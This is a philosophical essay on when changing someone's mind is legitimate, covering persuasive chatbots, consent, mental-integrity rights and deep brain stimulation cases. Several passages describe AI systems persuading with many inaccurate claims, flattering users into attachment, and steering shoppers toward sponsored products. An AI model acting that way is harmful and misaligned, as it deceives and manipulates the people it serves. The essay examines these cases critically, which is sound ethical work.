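Pugh and colleagues hold that a change can matter whatever caused it, so they think it is less important than it seems whether DBS directly alters personality. The cause would affect the choice of treatment if something else worked equally well without directly altering personality, but people offered DBS seldom have such an alternative. That is a good reason for a doctor not to wait until the cause is known, but a weaker one for somebody judging an influence that nobody asked for.

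Even a clear answer might not show whether the patient reasoned his way to the change, which is what the route test depends on. Recovery can make a patient irritable without his weighing anything, and a patient who gets his new energy from the stimulation may still think hard about his marriage.

### Words always pass through the senses

If Bublitz's definition is read literally, everything a chatbot writes is indirect influence, including threats, lies and flattery, because the text reaches the user through her eyes. A rule against direct interventions alone would therefore permit all of it. Bublitz does not claim that indirect influence is always acceptable, and he concedes that people lack full control over how a heartbreaking story affects them.

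A more useful version of the test is whether the user would still have changed her mind if the reasons had been bad or missing. If so, her weighing of reasons contributed little to the change. Researchers can investigate this by altering the reasons an AI gives and measuring how much users' views still change.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments on what makes chatbots persuasive. *Science* published the study in December 2025; the figures here are from the July preprint. In the experiments, 76,977 UK adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them on political issues. The conversations covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a statement out of 100 before and after, and the researchers compared their answers with those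 of people who had no such conversation.

Each model followed one of eight randomly chosen strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values, or concentrating on facts and evidence. Models told to concentrate on facts were the most persuasive, moving opinion by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the message to the individual added less than half a point. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, and the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation between conditions. This is a correlation, and telling a model to use facts may change more about a conversation than the number of claims in it. For one model, GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained about a month later.

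So far this looks like persuasion by reasons, but the techniques that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, according to an AI checker whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% when it was given other instructions. In the most persuasive set-ups, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, which is roughly 6.6 inaccurate claims per conversation. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%, or roughly 0.9 inaccurate claims.

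The inaccuracies may be a by-product of making so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. But its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so we can infer little from this about how listeners would respond to much worse evidence.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked US adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, then had an AI argue against it. In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, average confidence in the theory fell by 10.9 points out of 100. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. Warning participants that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect, and neither did telling the model to inform rather than persuade. These comparisons could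 reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points, so they may have missed smaller ones.

A second experiment, with 903 people, suggests that a back-and-forth conversation isn't essential either. A single message tailored to the participant's theory lowered confidence in it by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full dialogue and 1.4 for an unrelated chat. Earlier data also showed a larger effect on people who scored higher on open-minded thinking, as one would expect if they were weighing the evidence. However, the researchers measured that trait only after the conversation.

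*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that giving information about an issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but, in one study, the worst for changing behaviour. So if a chatbot gets someone to sign a petition, the experiments on belief don't show that it did so by giving them reasons.

### Whether a flood of facts engages reason

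Listeners might be persuaded because they weigh each claim and the claims seem relevant and true, or because they hear many claims they can't answer and conclude that the position must have some merit. Either process would produce most of these results, since both would change listeners' minds more when the AI offered plenty of facts than when it offered none.

*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) lists flooding someone with irrelevant information among the ways to bypass reason, along with withholding information and repeating a statement until it seems true. A flood of relevant claims can have a similar effect. If an AI makes 22 claims in nine minutes, one arrives about every 25 seconds, which is too fast for almost anyone to check them.

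The evidence is mixed on which listener is more typical. Hackenburg and colleagues' link between the number of claims and persuasion fits a listener who simply counts claims. But when Costello and colleagues had the model write replies about half as long, with a third fewer claims, confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 13.8 points, if anything a larger drop than with the longer replies. A better experiment would hold the number of claims fixed and vary their relevance. If twenty irrelevant facts persuaded people as well as twenty relevant ones, the listeners would be counting.

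A careful listener also needs a way to find out that a source is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), when participants got no feedback, whether an assistant had been helpful or unhelpful did not affect how persuasive it was. Someone who asks a chatbot about immigration policy rarely gets feedback. Knowing that the AI is trying to sell something may not help much either. In the shopping experiment of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 55.5% of participants chose a sponsored product when an AI promoted it, despite a label and a warning, compared with 26.8% when the AI only placed sponsored products first.

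A false claim can persuade someone without bypassing her reason. A juror who convicts on forged evidence has used her judgment, and the forger has still wronged her. The forgery might pass Douglas's condition, because the juror's reasoning was sensitive to the evidence in front of her, but it fails Shaw's because the evidence was bad. Shaw's condition gives the better result here, and it is probably easier for an AI to apply, since an AI can check its own claims more readily than it can observe how a user thinks. But the test then depends on whether what the AI said was true, and not only on the route of the influence.

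### The diner, the companion and the coach

The meat case passes every version of the test, because the arguments were sound and the man could have rejected a bad one. He may still wish he had never had the conversation. Shaw discusses someone who learns that a profitable course of action is wrong and can't shake off the belief, even though he wants to. She thinks he has lost no autonomy, because he could have resisted the argument if he had found it unpersuasive. She also doesn't object to rapid change, which was a problem for the size test. A reckless driver who reforms after one visit to a ward of crash victims has not lost any autonomy.

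The companion passes the literal version, since compliments are words, but it probably fails the functional one. A true compliment gives the user a reason to think well of herself, but very little reason to prefer the chatbot to her friends. If she found out that it praises everybody in the same way and felt just as attached to it, her attachment could hardly have rested on the praise as evidence of anything. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues classify flattery as influence that is hard to resist, a separate category from influence that bypasses reason, though they acknowledge that the categories overlap.

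Human friendships don't usually rest on reasons either, which makes it hard to condemn the companion chatbot on these grounds. People grow fond of whoever sat next to them at school, and a friend's warmth influences them without any argument. Douglas claims only that some reason-insensitive influences violate the right, so a friend's influence may be acceptable. But then something besides the route of the influence has to explain why the chatbot's warmth is objectionable and the friend's is not.

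The coach could fail this test as badly as the companion. Its user already knows why he should stop drinking, but that hasn't removed the craving, so more arguments probably won't either. A successful coach might have him repeatedly picture a drink and then imagine being sick, until the thought of alcohol put him off. If that worked, it would do so without him weighing any reasons. Schermer and Focquaert point out that people can have good reasons to want a different trait even when reasoning won't produce it, and they accept passive means if the person autonomously chooses them and endorses the result. The drinker did choose, but a test based only on the route can't account for his request.

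## Judging by consent given beforehand

The drinker asked his coach to change what he wanted, and doctors give such requests great weight. A surgeon who implants an electrode in an unwilling patient is assaulting her, even if the current helps her as much as it helps a patient who agreed to the same treatment. This suggests a consent test, under which changing someone's mind is illegitimate if they did not agree to it beforehand.

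Requiring consent beforehand protects people from changes they would approve of only afterwards. In Carroll and colleagues' model, Bob comes to love conspiracy theories and approves of his conversion only once it has happened. He would have refused if the system had needed his permission first. This protection is weaker if the system has been talking to him for months before it asks, because those conversations may have shaped his answer.

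### A right against mental interference

In *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, Douglas and Forsberg (2021) imagine an intruder who creeps into a bedroom and injects the sleeper with a tiny amount of sterile saline. The saline has no noticeable effect, but the intruder has done something worse than enter the room. A right to bodily integrity, which forbids significant interference with someone's body without consent, explains why. Douglas and Forsberg then ask whether the law should also recognise a right to mental integrity, which would forbid some kinds of interference with the mind without consent.

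One of Douglas and Forsberg's arguments compares two drinks. A well-meaning barista thinks a regular customer looks down and slips a mild, short-acting antidepressant into his coffee, which lifts his mood for a few hours. In a second version, he looks wheezy and she slips him a mild asthma drug that helps him breathe. The two drugs interfere with his body to a similar degree, but Douglas and Forsberg find the antidepressant more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way. A duty not to interfere with other people's minds would explain the difference, though a customer who would object equally to both drinks has no difference to explain. Douglas and Forsberg are not convinced that the law should recognise a right against mental interference. Douglas (2024) defends a moral version of the right in *An Intuitive, Abductive Argument for a Right against Mental Interference*, arguing that five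 other explanations of why such acts are wrong each leave some of the wrong unexplained.

Defenders of the right disagree about what it forbids. Cassinadri (2025), in *The Right to Mental Integrity*, compares their definitions, which lead to different conclusions about the drugged coffee. Andrea Lavazza defines mental integrity most broadly, as a person's command of his own mind and brain data, which nobody may read, spread or alter to condition him without his consent. On this definition, the barista probably violated the right. For Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno, an act violates the right only if it directly accesses and manipulates neural signals, lacks informed consent, and causes physical or psychological harm. On their definition, the barista did not violate it, because the customer only felt better for a few hours. *On Neurorights* attributes the disagreement to Lavazza treating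 mental integrity as much the same thing as freedom of thought, while Ienca and Andorno tie it to harm.

Cassinadri keeps the harm condition but drops the one about neural signals. For him, someone violates the right if they significantly influence a person without informed consent, in a way that bypasses reasoning and causes mental harm. The harm can be suffering or the loss of some mental ability. He borrows a case from Douglas in which one manipulator makes Lucien gloomy in his dreams and another makes him less gloomy. Only the first harms Lucien, but both interfere with his control of his own mind, which Cassinadri protects under a separate right to cognitive liberty.

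These differences matter for AI. Ienca and Andorno's definition would exclude every chatbot, because words on a screen do not access neural signals directly, while Cassinadri's could cover a chatbot that bypassed its user's reasoning and left her miserable. But a harm condition weakens the role of consent. If the barista needed no permission because her drug did some good, the customer's lack of consent was not enough to make the change illegitimate. A test based on consent alone has to drop the harm condition, and it then covers a great many changes.

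### Too many violations and too much faith in consent

Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel (2024), in *Neurorights in question*, object that some definitions of the right are so broad that people would violate it all the time. A colleague who hums a tune without asking first may leave it in someone's head for the afternoon. If she has violated the right, then violating it matters little, and serious cases start to look trivial too.

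One way to repair the test is to ignore small effects. Cassinadri describes Douglas's proposed threshold, which depends on how many mental states an influence affects, how central they are, and how large and permanent the change is. A perfume that slightly lifts other people's moods would presumably fall below it, while one that made everyone fall in love with its wearer would be well above it. Cassinadri accepts that nobody has found a clear line between the two. The threshold is also another version of the size test, and honest arguments can have large, central and permanent effects too.

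Douglas and Forsberg also limit which means of influence can infringe mental integrity. Telling someone a story so disgusting that he retches does not infringe his bodily integrity, they say, although spiking his drink to make him retch would. They similarly doubt that a persuasive argument infringes anyone's mental integrity, even if it changes him a great deal without his consent. This is sensible, but it makes the need for consent depend on how someone is influenced.

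Aas, in *In defence of mental integrity*, replies that integrity rights protect a boundary to keep the system behind it integrated. Territorial integrity is one of Aas's examples. A foreign radio signal crosses a border without breaking up the country, but an army might break it up. On this view, crossing the mind's boundary without consent is not always a trespass. Aas also answers a further objection from Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel, that the right is superfluous because ideas such as autonomy, privacy and manipulation already explain most of the wrongs. Aas argues that the mind's boundary differs from the boundaries that define our rights over our bodies, selves or lives. That may be true, but an AI system cannot apply Aas's view until someone can say which influences damage a mind's integration.

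Blumenthal-Barby and Ubel also think that talk of rights gives consent too much weight, because it implies that altering someone's mind is permissible whenever he agrees. Aas's boundary helps little with this problem, because the person has agreed to let it be crossed. For example, a patient may freely choose stimulation and later feel that his moods belong to someone else.

Cassinadri answers that such a patient has waived part of his right. Someone who knows the risks can accept a slight change of personality in return for relief, and nobody has violated their rights. But Cassinadri tentatively holds that people cannot waive the capacity to control their own minds. On this view, a patient could accept the risk of becoming more irritable, but a cult recruit could not consent to losing her ability to question the leader. That limit seems right, though it rules out only extreme cases, because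 people can come to want very different things while keeping full control of their minds.

### Agreeing to want something else

In her 2014 book on transformative experience, the philosopher L. A. Paul explains why agreeing to such a change is difficult. In Villiger's summary, some experiences teach people things they could not have learned otherwise and radically change their point of view. Paul's best-known example is an offer to become a vampire. Friends who have accepted say they would never go back, but they now judge by what vampires care about. The human deciding does not know what that life is like or whether to trust the tastes she would have in it.

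The difficulty remains even if someone can predict the change exactly. Suppose a cautious woman values a careful life at 8 and a carefree one at 3, and a treatment would make her carefree and reverse those scores. The treatment is a loss of 5 by her present values and a gain of 5 by the values she would have afterwards. A doctor can tell her all of this without telling her which scores to use. If she is asked for consent beforehand, she decides by her present values. Using present values protects Bob from the conspiracy theorists, but it is less obviously right for the woman if her caution is a symptom of the disorder being treated.

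A patient could ask how similar patients fared. If 90 out of 100 are glad they had the treatment, that is some evidence in its favour, though like the vampires they are judging by the values it gave them. Paul suggests that she choose instead by whether she wants to discover who she would become. She can honestly agree to that, but then she has agreed only to find out what she will value, not to any particular values.

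Interviews suggest that some patients think in these terms. In *Adolescent OCD Patient and Caregiver Perspectives on Identity, Authenticity, and Normalcy*, Smith, Dorfman and colleagues asked American adolescents with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and parents or other caregivers, what DBS might do to the patients. The patients had not had DBS, which US regulators allow for OCD only in adults. All 19 patients in the analysis expected it to affect their identity, but only 11 of the 21 caregivers did. Eleven patients thought the effect could be good, often because they might find out who they were without the disorder.

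Nine patients worried that an instant cure would disrupt their identity, for instance by sparing them the work of therapy, and some saw it as a kind of cheating. No caregiver mentioned this. Fourteen patients expected DBS to affect their authenticity, and 12 of those feared a bad effect, such as emotions that seemed to come from the device. One said she couldn't imagine herself without OCD. These are guesses by a small group about a treatment they haven't had, so they don't predict what DBS would do, but they show that a parent and child could agree to the same operation while expecting different changes. This matters because a parent usually has to authorise surgery on a minor.

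Full information about the risks might not have prepared the adult patient whom Smith and colleagues call Mr. A for life after surgery. His OCD had been so severe that he could not live alone. Eight months after surgery, his score on the standard severity scale had fallen from 30 to 6, low enough that he no longer counted as ill. He had hoped to go to college and start dating. He exceeded those goals by so much that he struggled to work out who he was, and he told researchers that he no longer knew how to react to ordinary situations. He recommended that future patients get support before and after surgery, which seems wiser than lengthening the consent form.

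Sometimes the changed person wants something that the original agreement ruled out. Cassinadri discusses Rita Leggett, a woman with epilepsy whose brain implant warned her of coming seizures so that she could take medication. She came to experience the device as part of herself, and its removal against her wishes caused her severe and lasting harm. Even if she had promised at the start to give it back, she would have done so before she knew what living with it was like. *Consent in flux*, a 2026 paper on brain-computer interfaces, calls this the diachronic consent problem, in which people consent before a device changes them and live with the result afterward.

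Doctors can ask for consent again during treatment, but stimulation sometimes impairs a patient's capacity to decide, and agreement from someone the treatment has already changed is closer to approval afterwards than to consent beforehand. *What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want* proposes a stricter rule for brain devices outside medicine. Under this rule, people could not waive these rights at all, because they cannot foresee what a powerful new device would do to their identity and might be unable to go back. The rule would prevent some disasters, but the same reasoning would count against having a first child, which can also change a person in ways she cannot foresee or undo.

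### What to tell someone about to take psilocybin

A patient with depression who agrees to psychedelic therapy hopes to feel better, but she may not expect the therapy to change her mind about whether the universe is conscious. It is unclear how likely such a change is, because Timmermann and colleagues found a lasting shift in such beliefs and a later study found little or none. Before-and-after surveys also cannot rule out that people who seek out psychedelics were already moving toward those beliefs.

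Patients can consent to a treatment without knowing how it will turn out, provided they have some idea of the stakes and the odds, as they do with most surgery. Some ethicists set the standard too high and doubt that anyone can give informed consent to this kind of therapy. They argue that the patient needs an account of the treatment that leaves out nothing important, so that she can judge whether it fits her values. In their view she can't judge that in advance, because she can't know what the experience will be like and it may change her values.

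The drug may change a patient's religious beliefs, so there is a good case for mentioning belief change on the consent form. A committed atheist or a devout Catholic might refuse the drug for that reason alone. But the effect may be rare or nonexistent, and a warning could frighten off patients who would have recovered. Telling a patient to expect a spiritual change just before she spends hours in a very unusual state of mind could also help cause one. On balance, it seems better to tell her in a sentence or two that some people report lasting changes in their beliefs about reality, and that studies disagree about how often the drug causes them.

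A consent form is less useful for changes in values. An atheist can imagine believing in God well enough to know that she dislikes the idea. An ambitious lawyer has more trouble imagining not caring about her career, because she will judge whatever she pictures by her current ambitions.

### Preferences about how one changes

Consent to a treatment is usually a single yes or no, but people can have more detailed views about how they want to change. Franklin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of preference about change. A meta-preference is about which preferences to have, as when someone with racist instincts wishes he didn't have them. A preference-change preference is about how preferences form. The drinker could have both. He wants to stop wanting alcohol, and he might accept unpleasant mental exercises but refuse to let the coach scare him with invented statistics about liver disease.

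Such preferences would give an AI more guidance than a signature. If a user says on the first day, "argue with me as hard as you like, but don't flatter me", the instruction covers thousands of conversations that neither side could have foreseen. A preference can also permit influence that bypasses reasoning. *Choosing how to decide*, a 2026 paper on end-of-life care, proposes that patients choose how they and their doctors will reach decisions, including through nudges or recommendations. The paper accepts that a nudge can be undue influence on a patient who has not agreed to it, but argues that valid consent removes the objection, just as it makes hypnosis acceptable. A test based on consent can therefore account for the drinker's request, which the route test could not.

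Most users will never state such preferences, and filling in the gaps is risky. Franklin and colleagues see strong reason to want changes that serve one's interests and goals and come about without manipulation. To apply this as a default for everyone, an AI would need to know what manipulation is, which is part of what a test is supposed to settle. The AI also can't simply ask what the user would want after calm, well-informed reflection. As Franklin and colleagues point out, choosing calm reflection as the standard is itself a meta-preference, and some people think their true preferences emerge in emotional moments.

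They also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. A man who loves pop music may vaguely wish he liked opera. If a music app acted on that wish and spent a year steering him away from pop, he would have grounds for complaint.

### What opening a chat permits

Users formally agree to whatever is in an app's terms of service, but *Ethical Issues for Direct-to-Consumer Digital Psychotherapy Apps* observes that therapy apps put their warnings in dense, formal agreements that most people don't read carefully. Users may also assume that an app presented as therapy has the same obligations as a therapist. Even for human therapists, there is less guidance on consent than one might expect. In *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?*, Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025) note that ethicists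 discuss the need for consent much less often when an intervention is psychological than when it is bodily.

It is more plausible that opening a chat implies consent to its ordinary effects. Someone who asks when the Ottoman Empire fell has agreed to have her beliefs changed by the answer, but not to a change in how much she values her friends. Implied consent can cover only effects that users know about, and hardly anyone knows how a year of daily conversation with a chatbot affects a person.

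A company could ask people for their consent directly. In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) explained to 1,518 UK citizens what a nudge is and asked each of them to consent to one. Of these, 437 (29%) refused. The researchers then nudged everyone, including those who had refused. Participants could give between £0 and £10 of extra winnings to a charity they chose, with £2 marked as the default. Those who had refused kept the default about as often as those who had agreed (66% and 68%) and gave similar amounts on average (£4.10 and £4.50).

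The participants then learned whether the researchers had respected their answer. On scales from 0 to 10, those who had refused reported about 1.3 points more resentment and 1.6 points less happiness than those who had agreed. Few people in either group wanted to change their donation. The refusers chose their own group, so they may have been less happy to begin with, though the gaps remained when Gerver and colleagues matched them with similar people who had agreed. Some of the resentment may also have come from being asked and then ignored, rather than from the nudge itself. Every participant saw a default, so the experiment cannot show how much the nudge influenced anyone. Still, it gives a practical reason for asking for consent. The refusers behaved almost exactly like everyone else, so a company that looked only at its users' behaviour would not have known that they objected.

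The way a company asks for consent can undermine that consent. On its sign-up screen, a company could describe flattery as "personal warmth", switch it on by default, and hide the alternative behind a small grey link. Kiener (2021), in *When do nudges undermine voluntary consent?*, argues that nudging a patient undermines her consent to a medical procedure if and only if the nudge cannot be "interpersonally justified" to her. A company that made flattery the default because flattered users keep paying would struggle to justify that choice to them.

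Specific, revocable permission would be better. The coach could name the desire it will work on, describe the exercises, set a date to review them, and explain how to stop. Asking for this permission is reasonable when a system sets out to change what someone wants. Asking before every conversation would be a nuisance, and users would soon accept without reading.

It can be unclear whether to honor a request to revoke permission. Suppose the drinker agrees to the exercises on Monday, then tells the coach on Friday night, outside a bar, that he has changed his mind. Stopping would give in to the desire he asked the coach to weaken, but continuing would mean his permission was never revocable. They could agree on Monday that a request to stop made after nine in the evening takes effect the next morning. This delay barely limits his freedom when the coach is a chatbot, because he can always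 close the app. It would limit a patient with an implant more, unless she could switch the implant off herself.

### Who agreed to what

In the meat case, the user never asked anyone to change his diet, but he chose to discuss the ethics of eating animals, and anyone who does that knows he might lose the argument. He could not have agreed to the conclusion in advance, because then there would have been nothing to discuss. His implied consent to the discussion seems to be enough. If he had asked for a beef stew recipe and the assistant had volunteered its arguments, he would not have given even that consent, and a strict consent test would condemn the change however sound the arguments were. Most people would probably find the assistant tiresome but would not call the change illegitimate.

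The coach does best on this test, provided it explains its methods, because the user chose the goal and can then choose the exercises too. But his consent doesn't cover everything that might follow. If the exercises also put him off the friends he used to drink with, he may feel that somebody should have warned him.

The companion's user agreed to company and perhaps to compliments, but nobody asked whether she wanted to end up preferring a chatbot to her friends. Under this test the change in her is therefore illegitimate, as expected, but the company could reverse that verdict with a better sign-up screen. Suppose the screen says in large type that many users come to care more about their companion than about their friends, and she reads it, thinks about it and accepts, as a lonely person might. The chatbot then flatters her as before, and she still stops calling her friends. A woman who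 enters a convent also accepts that she will drift away from her old friends, and few people would think the convent had wronged her. Anyone who still objects to the companion needs a reason other than lack of consent.

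## Judging by fidelity to a true self

Friends of the companion's user might say that she isn't herself any more. Even an honest sign-up screen wouldn't resolve their complaint, because it doesn't depend on what she agreed to. The complaint suggests a different test, that changing someone's mind is illegitimate if it makes them less themselves. The drinker could defend his request the same way if he regards the craving as something that happens to him and the wish to stop as his own.

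Very large changes can pass this test, because they could bring a person closer to who she is. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu (2017), in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value*, use the example of Ebenezer Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol* who turns generous overnight. Few readers complain that the ghosts destroyed the real Scrooge. But applying the test requires an account of the true self, and philosophers have several, which can lead to different conclusions about the same patient.

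### The man who took up Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutchman who had lived with OCD for 46 years. In December 2006 he received electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward. Within six months, with therapy added, his score on the standard severity scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and assertive, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

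About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He had never cared much about music, and for decades he had kept to the same Dutch songs, the Rolling Stones above all, and the Beatles. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs and listened to almost nothing else for years. Whenever the stimulator's batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites without noticing. Mantione and colleagues suggest that the stimulation may have changed how his brain responded to rhythm and tone, or that Cash suited the confident man he had become.

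Sanneke de Haan and colleagues later interviewed the same man for *Becoming more oneself?*, where he appears as Adrian. He estimated he had lost 95% of his compulsions, and he believed he was now the person he would have been if he hadn't fallen ill at 13. He had noticed some of his father's habits in himself and took them as a sign of the "natural Adrian". His wife was glad he suffered less, but she felt this was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops, missed the signs that he was annoying people, and told friends about the latest research on DBS without asking much about their lives. The couple tried other stimulation settings, but the compulsions came back immediately.

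### Four accounts of the real Adrian

On the essentialist view, everyone has a true self to discover, made of deep, partly biological traits that rarely change. Adrian reasons like an essentialist when he points to his father. If he is right, the disorder hid the real Adrian and the stimulation revealed him. But his wife could also be an essentialist and believe that the real Adrian was the man she married. He fell ill at 13, so nobody has met an adult Adrian without either the disorder or the treatment, and it is hard to see what else could settle which of them is right. The psychologist Nina Strohminger and her colleagues doubt that there is anything to settle. The British Psychological Society quotes them as writing that the idea of authentic parts of the self that can stay hidden indefinitely "borders on the superstitious".

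Existentialists hold that people make themselves, so a trait is authentic if the person reflects on it and embraces it. Pugh and colleagues describe a precise version of this view by David DeGrazia. A project of self-creation is authentic if it is honest and autonomous. It is autonomous if the person chooses it because she prefers it, has that preference because she identifies with it, and doesn't identify with it mainly because of influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. Adrian probably meets this test, since he chose the operation, likes the result, and doesn't seem to mind that an electric current helped change his tastes. His wife's opinion of who he is doesn't matter on this view.

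Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope object that such accounts don't help the people who most need them. A patient who can't tell which of her desires are her own learns only that whatever she commits to after careful thought will be hers. De Haan and colleagues point out a related problem: if a desire is mine because I endorse it, something must make the endorsement mine too, and if that is a further endorsement, it needs another behind it. This matters in practice for Adrian because he has already been treated when he gives his endorsement.

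*Memory Modification and Authenticity* notes that few philosophers now hold either view in its pure form. Pugh and colleagues combine the two in a dual-basis account. On their account, some of a person's traits are more or less fixed, but she can choose which to develop and which to play down. Her true self consists of the values and rational beliefs that fit together, and a change is authentic if she can make sense of it in terms of values she keeps throughout. They compare this to rebuilding a raft at sea, where the sailors need some planks to stand on while they replace others. For example, the ghosts persuaded Scrooge by showing him that he would die alone and despised, which he already didn't want.

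Adrian had wanted to be rid of his compulsions, so he can make sense of losing them, and probably of enjoying parties too. It is harder to see what in his earlier life led to his taste for Johnny Cash. Pugh and colleagues probably wouldn't worry much about that, because they care more about values than traits. The elderly man whom stimulation made hypersexual had urges that weren't his own, but he still disapproved of them and could weigh them against the benefits of treatment. A patient whom stimulation makes apathetic may stop caring about anything, including the apathy, so her doctor can learn much less from her wish to continue. A taste for country music is harmless by comparison. Adrian's lack of interest in his friends would be more serious if he used to care about them.

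This is the most promising of the accounts, but it has trouble with some cases of anorexia. Pugh and colleagues accept that someone who has had anorexia for many years may have built a coherent character around staying thin, and may hold that value authentically. The test would then count against a treatment that removed the value, unless another of her values gave her a reason to change. Pugh and colleagues also have no easy answer for a patient with two coherent sets of values, one organised around staying thin and one around getting well, because any value she might use to choose between them already belongs to one of the sets.

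Schechtman's narrative view replaces the search for a true self with two constraints on a person's story. Adrian must be able to explain his story (the articulation constraint), and it must fit the facts (the reality constraint). His story is that a disorder diverted him at 13 and an operation brought him back, while his wife's is that the operation made him a stranger. Both stories seem to meet both constraints, which illustrates de Haan and colleagues' complaint that the constraints are too loose to decide such disputes. They also worry that a doctor who thinks her patient needs a better story may help him get used to a side effect when she should be adjusting the current.

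### What patients mean by being themselves

Adrian was one of 18 patients with OCD whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed between 6 and 91 months after surgery. The researchers asked the patients whether they had changed as a person and let them decide what that meant. Thirteen felt that they had become more themselves, four felt unchanged, and one felt less herself. Some said that they were completely different and others that they hadn't changed at all, but both meant that they were now who they really were. One patient, Lea, said that the compulsions used to come first, with her somewhere behind them, and that now she was in front.

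These numbers don't show how common the experience is. De Haan and colleagues deliberately chose a varied group, and therapists recommended some patients for being articulate. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (Acevedo, Castle and colleagues, 2023) also describes selves re-emerging as the disorder receded. The researchers interviewed six Australian patients and six family members, but they invited only patients whom the treatment had helped. There is little other evidence on OCD. *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology* (Starke, Basaran Akmazoglu and colleagues, 2024) found 36 interview studies, four of them on OCD. Two of those four report on the same 18 Dutch patients, and another is about a single person.

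Patients' judgments of whether a change was authentic didn't depend only on whether they liked it. One patient, Janet, has spoken her mind more since her operation and lost friends over it. She also takes less interest in other people and can't concentrate long enough to read a magazine. She dislikes several of these changes, but she thinks this is who she really is and that the disorder had made her adapt too much to others. De Haan and colleagues point out that a patient could also enjoy a change that feels alien, though their interviews contain no clear case of this.

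Other changes felt both alien and unwelcome. The sex drive of the patient who felt less herself overall rose suddenly, and she said it was as if someone else with that desire were standing next to her. New settings returned her sex drive to normal, but she was still short-tempered. A therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that her short temper was new.

Twelve of the patients had wondered how to tell which changes belonged to them. Nine compared themselves with the person they had been before the disorder, which is difficult for anyone who fell ill as a child. Several relied on people who had known them for a long time. One man was pleased when his older sister said she could see the cheerful, mischievous boy she remembered. Another patient judged by how pleased she was with her new behaviour, although she also said her new assertiveness was her own even when she took it too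 far. Relatives may notice changes that a patient misses, but having to live with the result can affect their judgment.

Parkinson's patients gave much gloomier accounts in earlier interviews. Schüpbach and colleagues found in 2006 that 19 of 29 patients felt strange and unfamiliar to themselves after surgery, and Pugh cites a paper by Agid and colleagues from the same period in which patients no longer recognised themselves. Yet patients with either disease described becoming more direct, more irritable and freer with their opinions. De Haan and colleagues suggest that these changes are a welcome correction for people whom anxiety had held back, whereas Parkinson's patients mainly wanted to move better and may become disinhibited. If so, similar changes in behaviour can leave some patients feeling restored and others lost.

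Frederic Gilbert and colleagues, who interviewed 17 people with Parkinson's, call these two experiences restorative and deteriorative estrangement. In restorative estrangement, an involuntary change in the patient's character seems to bring back the person the disease had taken away. In deteriorative estrangement, the change seems to damage the self and leaves the patient feeling powerless. According to Pugh, which kind patients experienced was related to how they had seen themselves and their illness before surgery. A patient's feeling of being more or less himself may therefore reflect his earlier beliefs as much as the treatment.

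### Feeling like oneself on Prozac

Philosophers had already argued about authenticity when antidepressants became popular. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the American psychiatrist Peter Kramer described patients who became less depressed on Prozac and also more confident and sociable. One of them, whom he called Tess, told him some months after she stopped taking it that she was not herself. She had lived without Prozac for most of her life, but she now thought of the medicated Tess as the real one.

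The bioethicist Carl Elliott objected that a better personality on Prozac might still not be one's own. He also asked what a patient's unhappiness was about, and imagined an accountant in an Illinois suburb who feels alienated from his comfortable life. If that life really is empty, his alienation is a reasonable response, and a pill that removes it will leave him content with a life he was right to question. DeGrazia defended Prozac, arguing that a woman who takes it because she wants to be more outgoing can be creating herself, just as she could through therapy.

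Pugh and colleagues can explain why patients disagree about how the drug feels. A patient may find her good mood alien if the drug lifts it without affecting the apathy or sense of worthlessness that came with her depression, because she is now cheerful for no reason she can see. Talking therapy is less likely to have this effect, since in therapy she decides for herself to think differently. Another patient may recognise something in her new mood that was there before. Someone who took the drug to change can make sense of the change by remembering why she wanted it.

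That is a plausible account of the patients, but it doesn't help with the accountant. He could ask for the pill, feel like himself on it, and explain his recovery in terms of a long-standing wish to be happy. If something has gone wrong, it is that he can no longer see what is missing from his life, and that might be true even if he is entirely himself.

### Finding one's own values in other people

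Experiments suggest that when people say a trait belongs to someone's true self, they are describing their own values as well as that person. *Good Selves, True Selves*, by Faraci and Shoemaker, summarises the resulting theory that people tend to attribute a good action to who someone is deep down, and a bad one to something more external.

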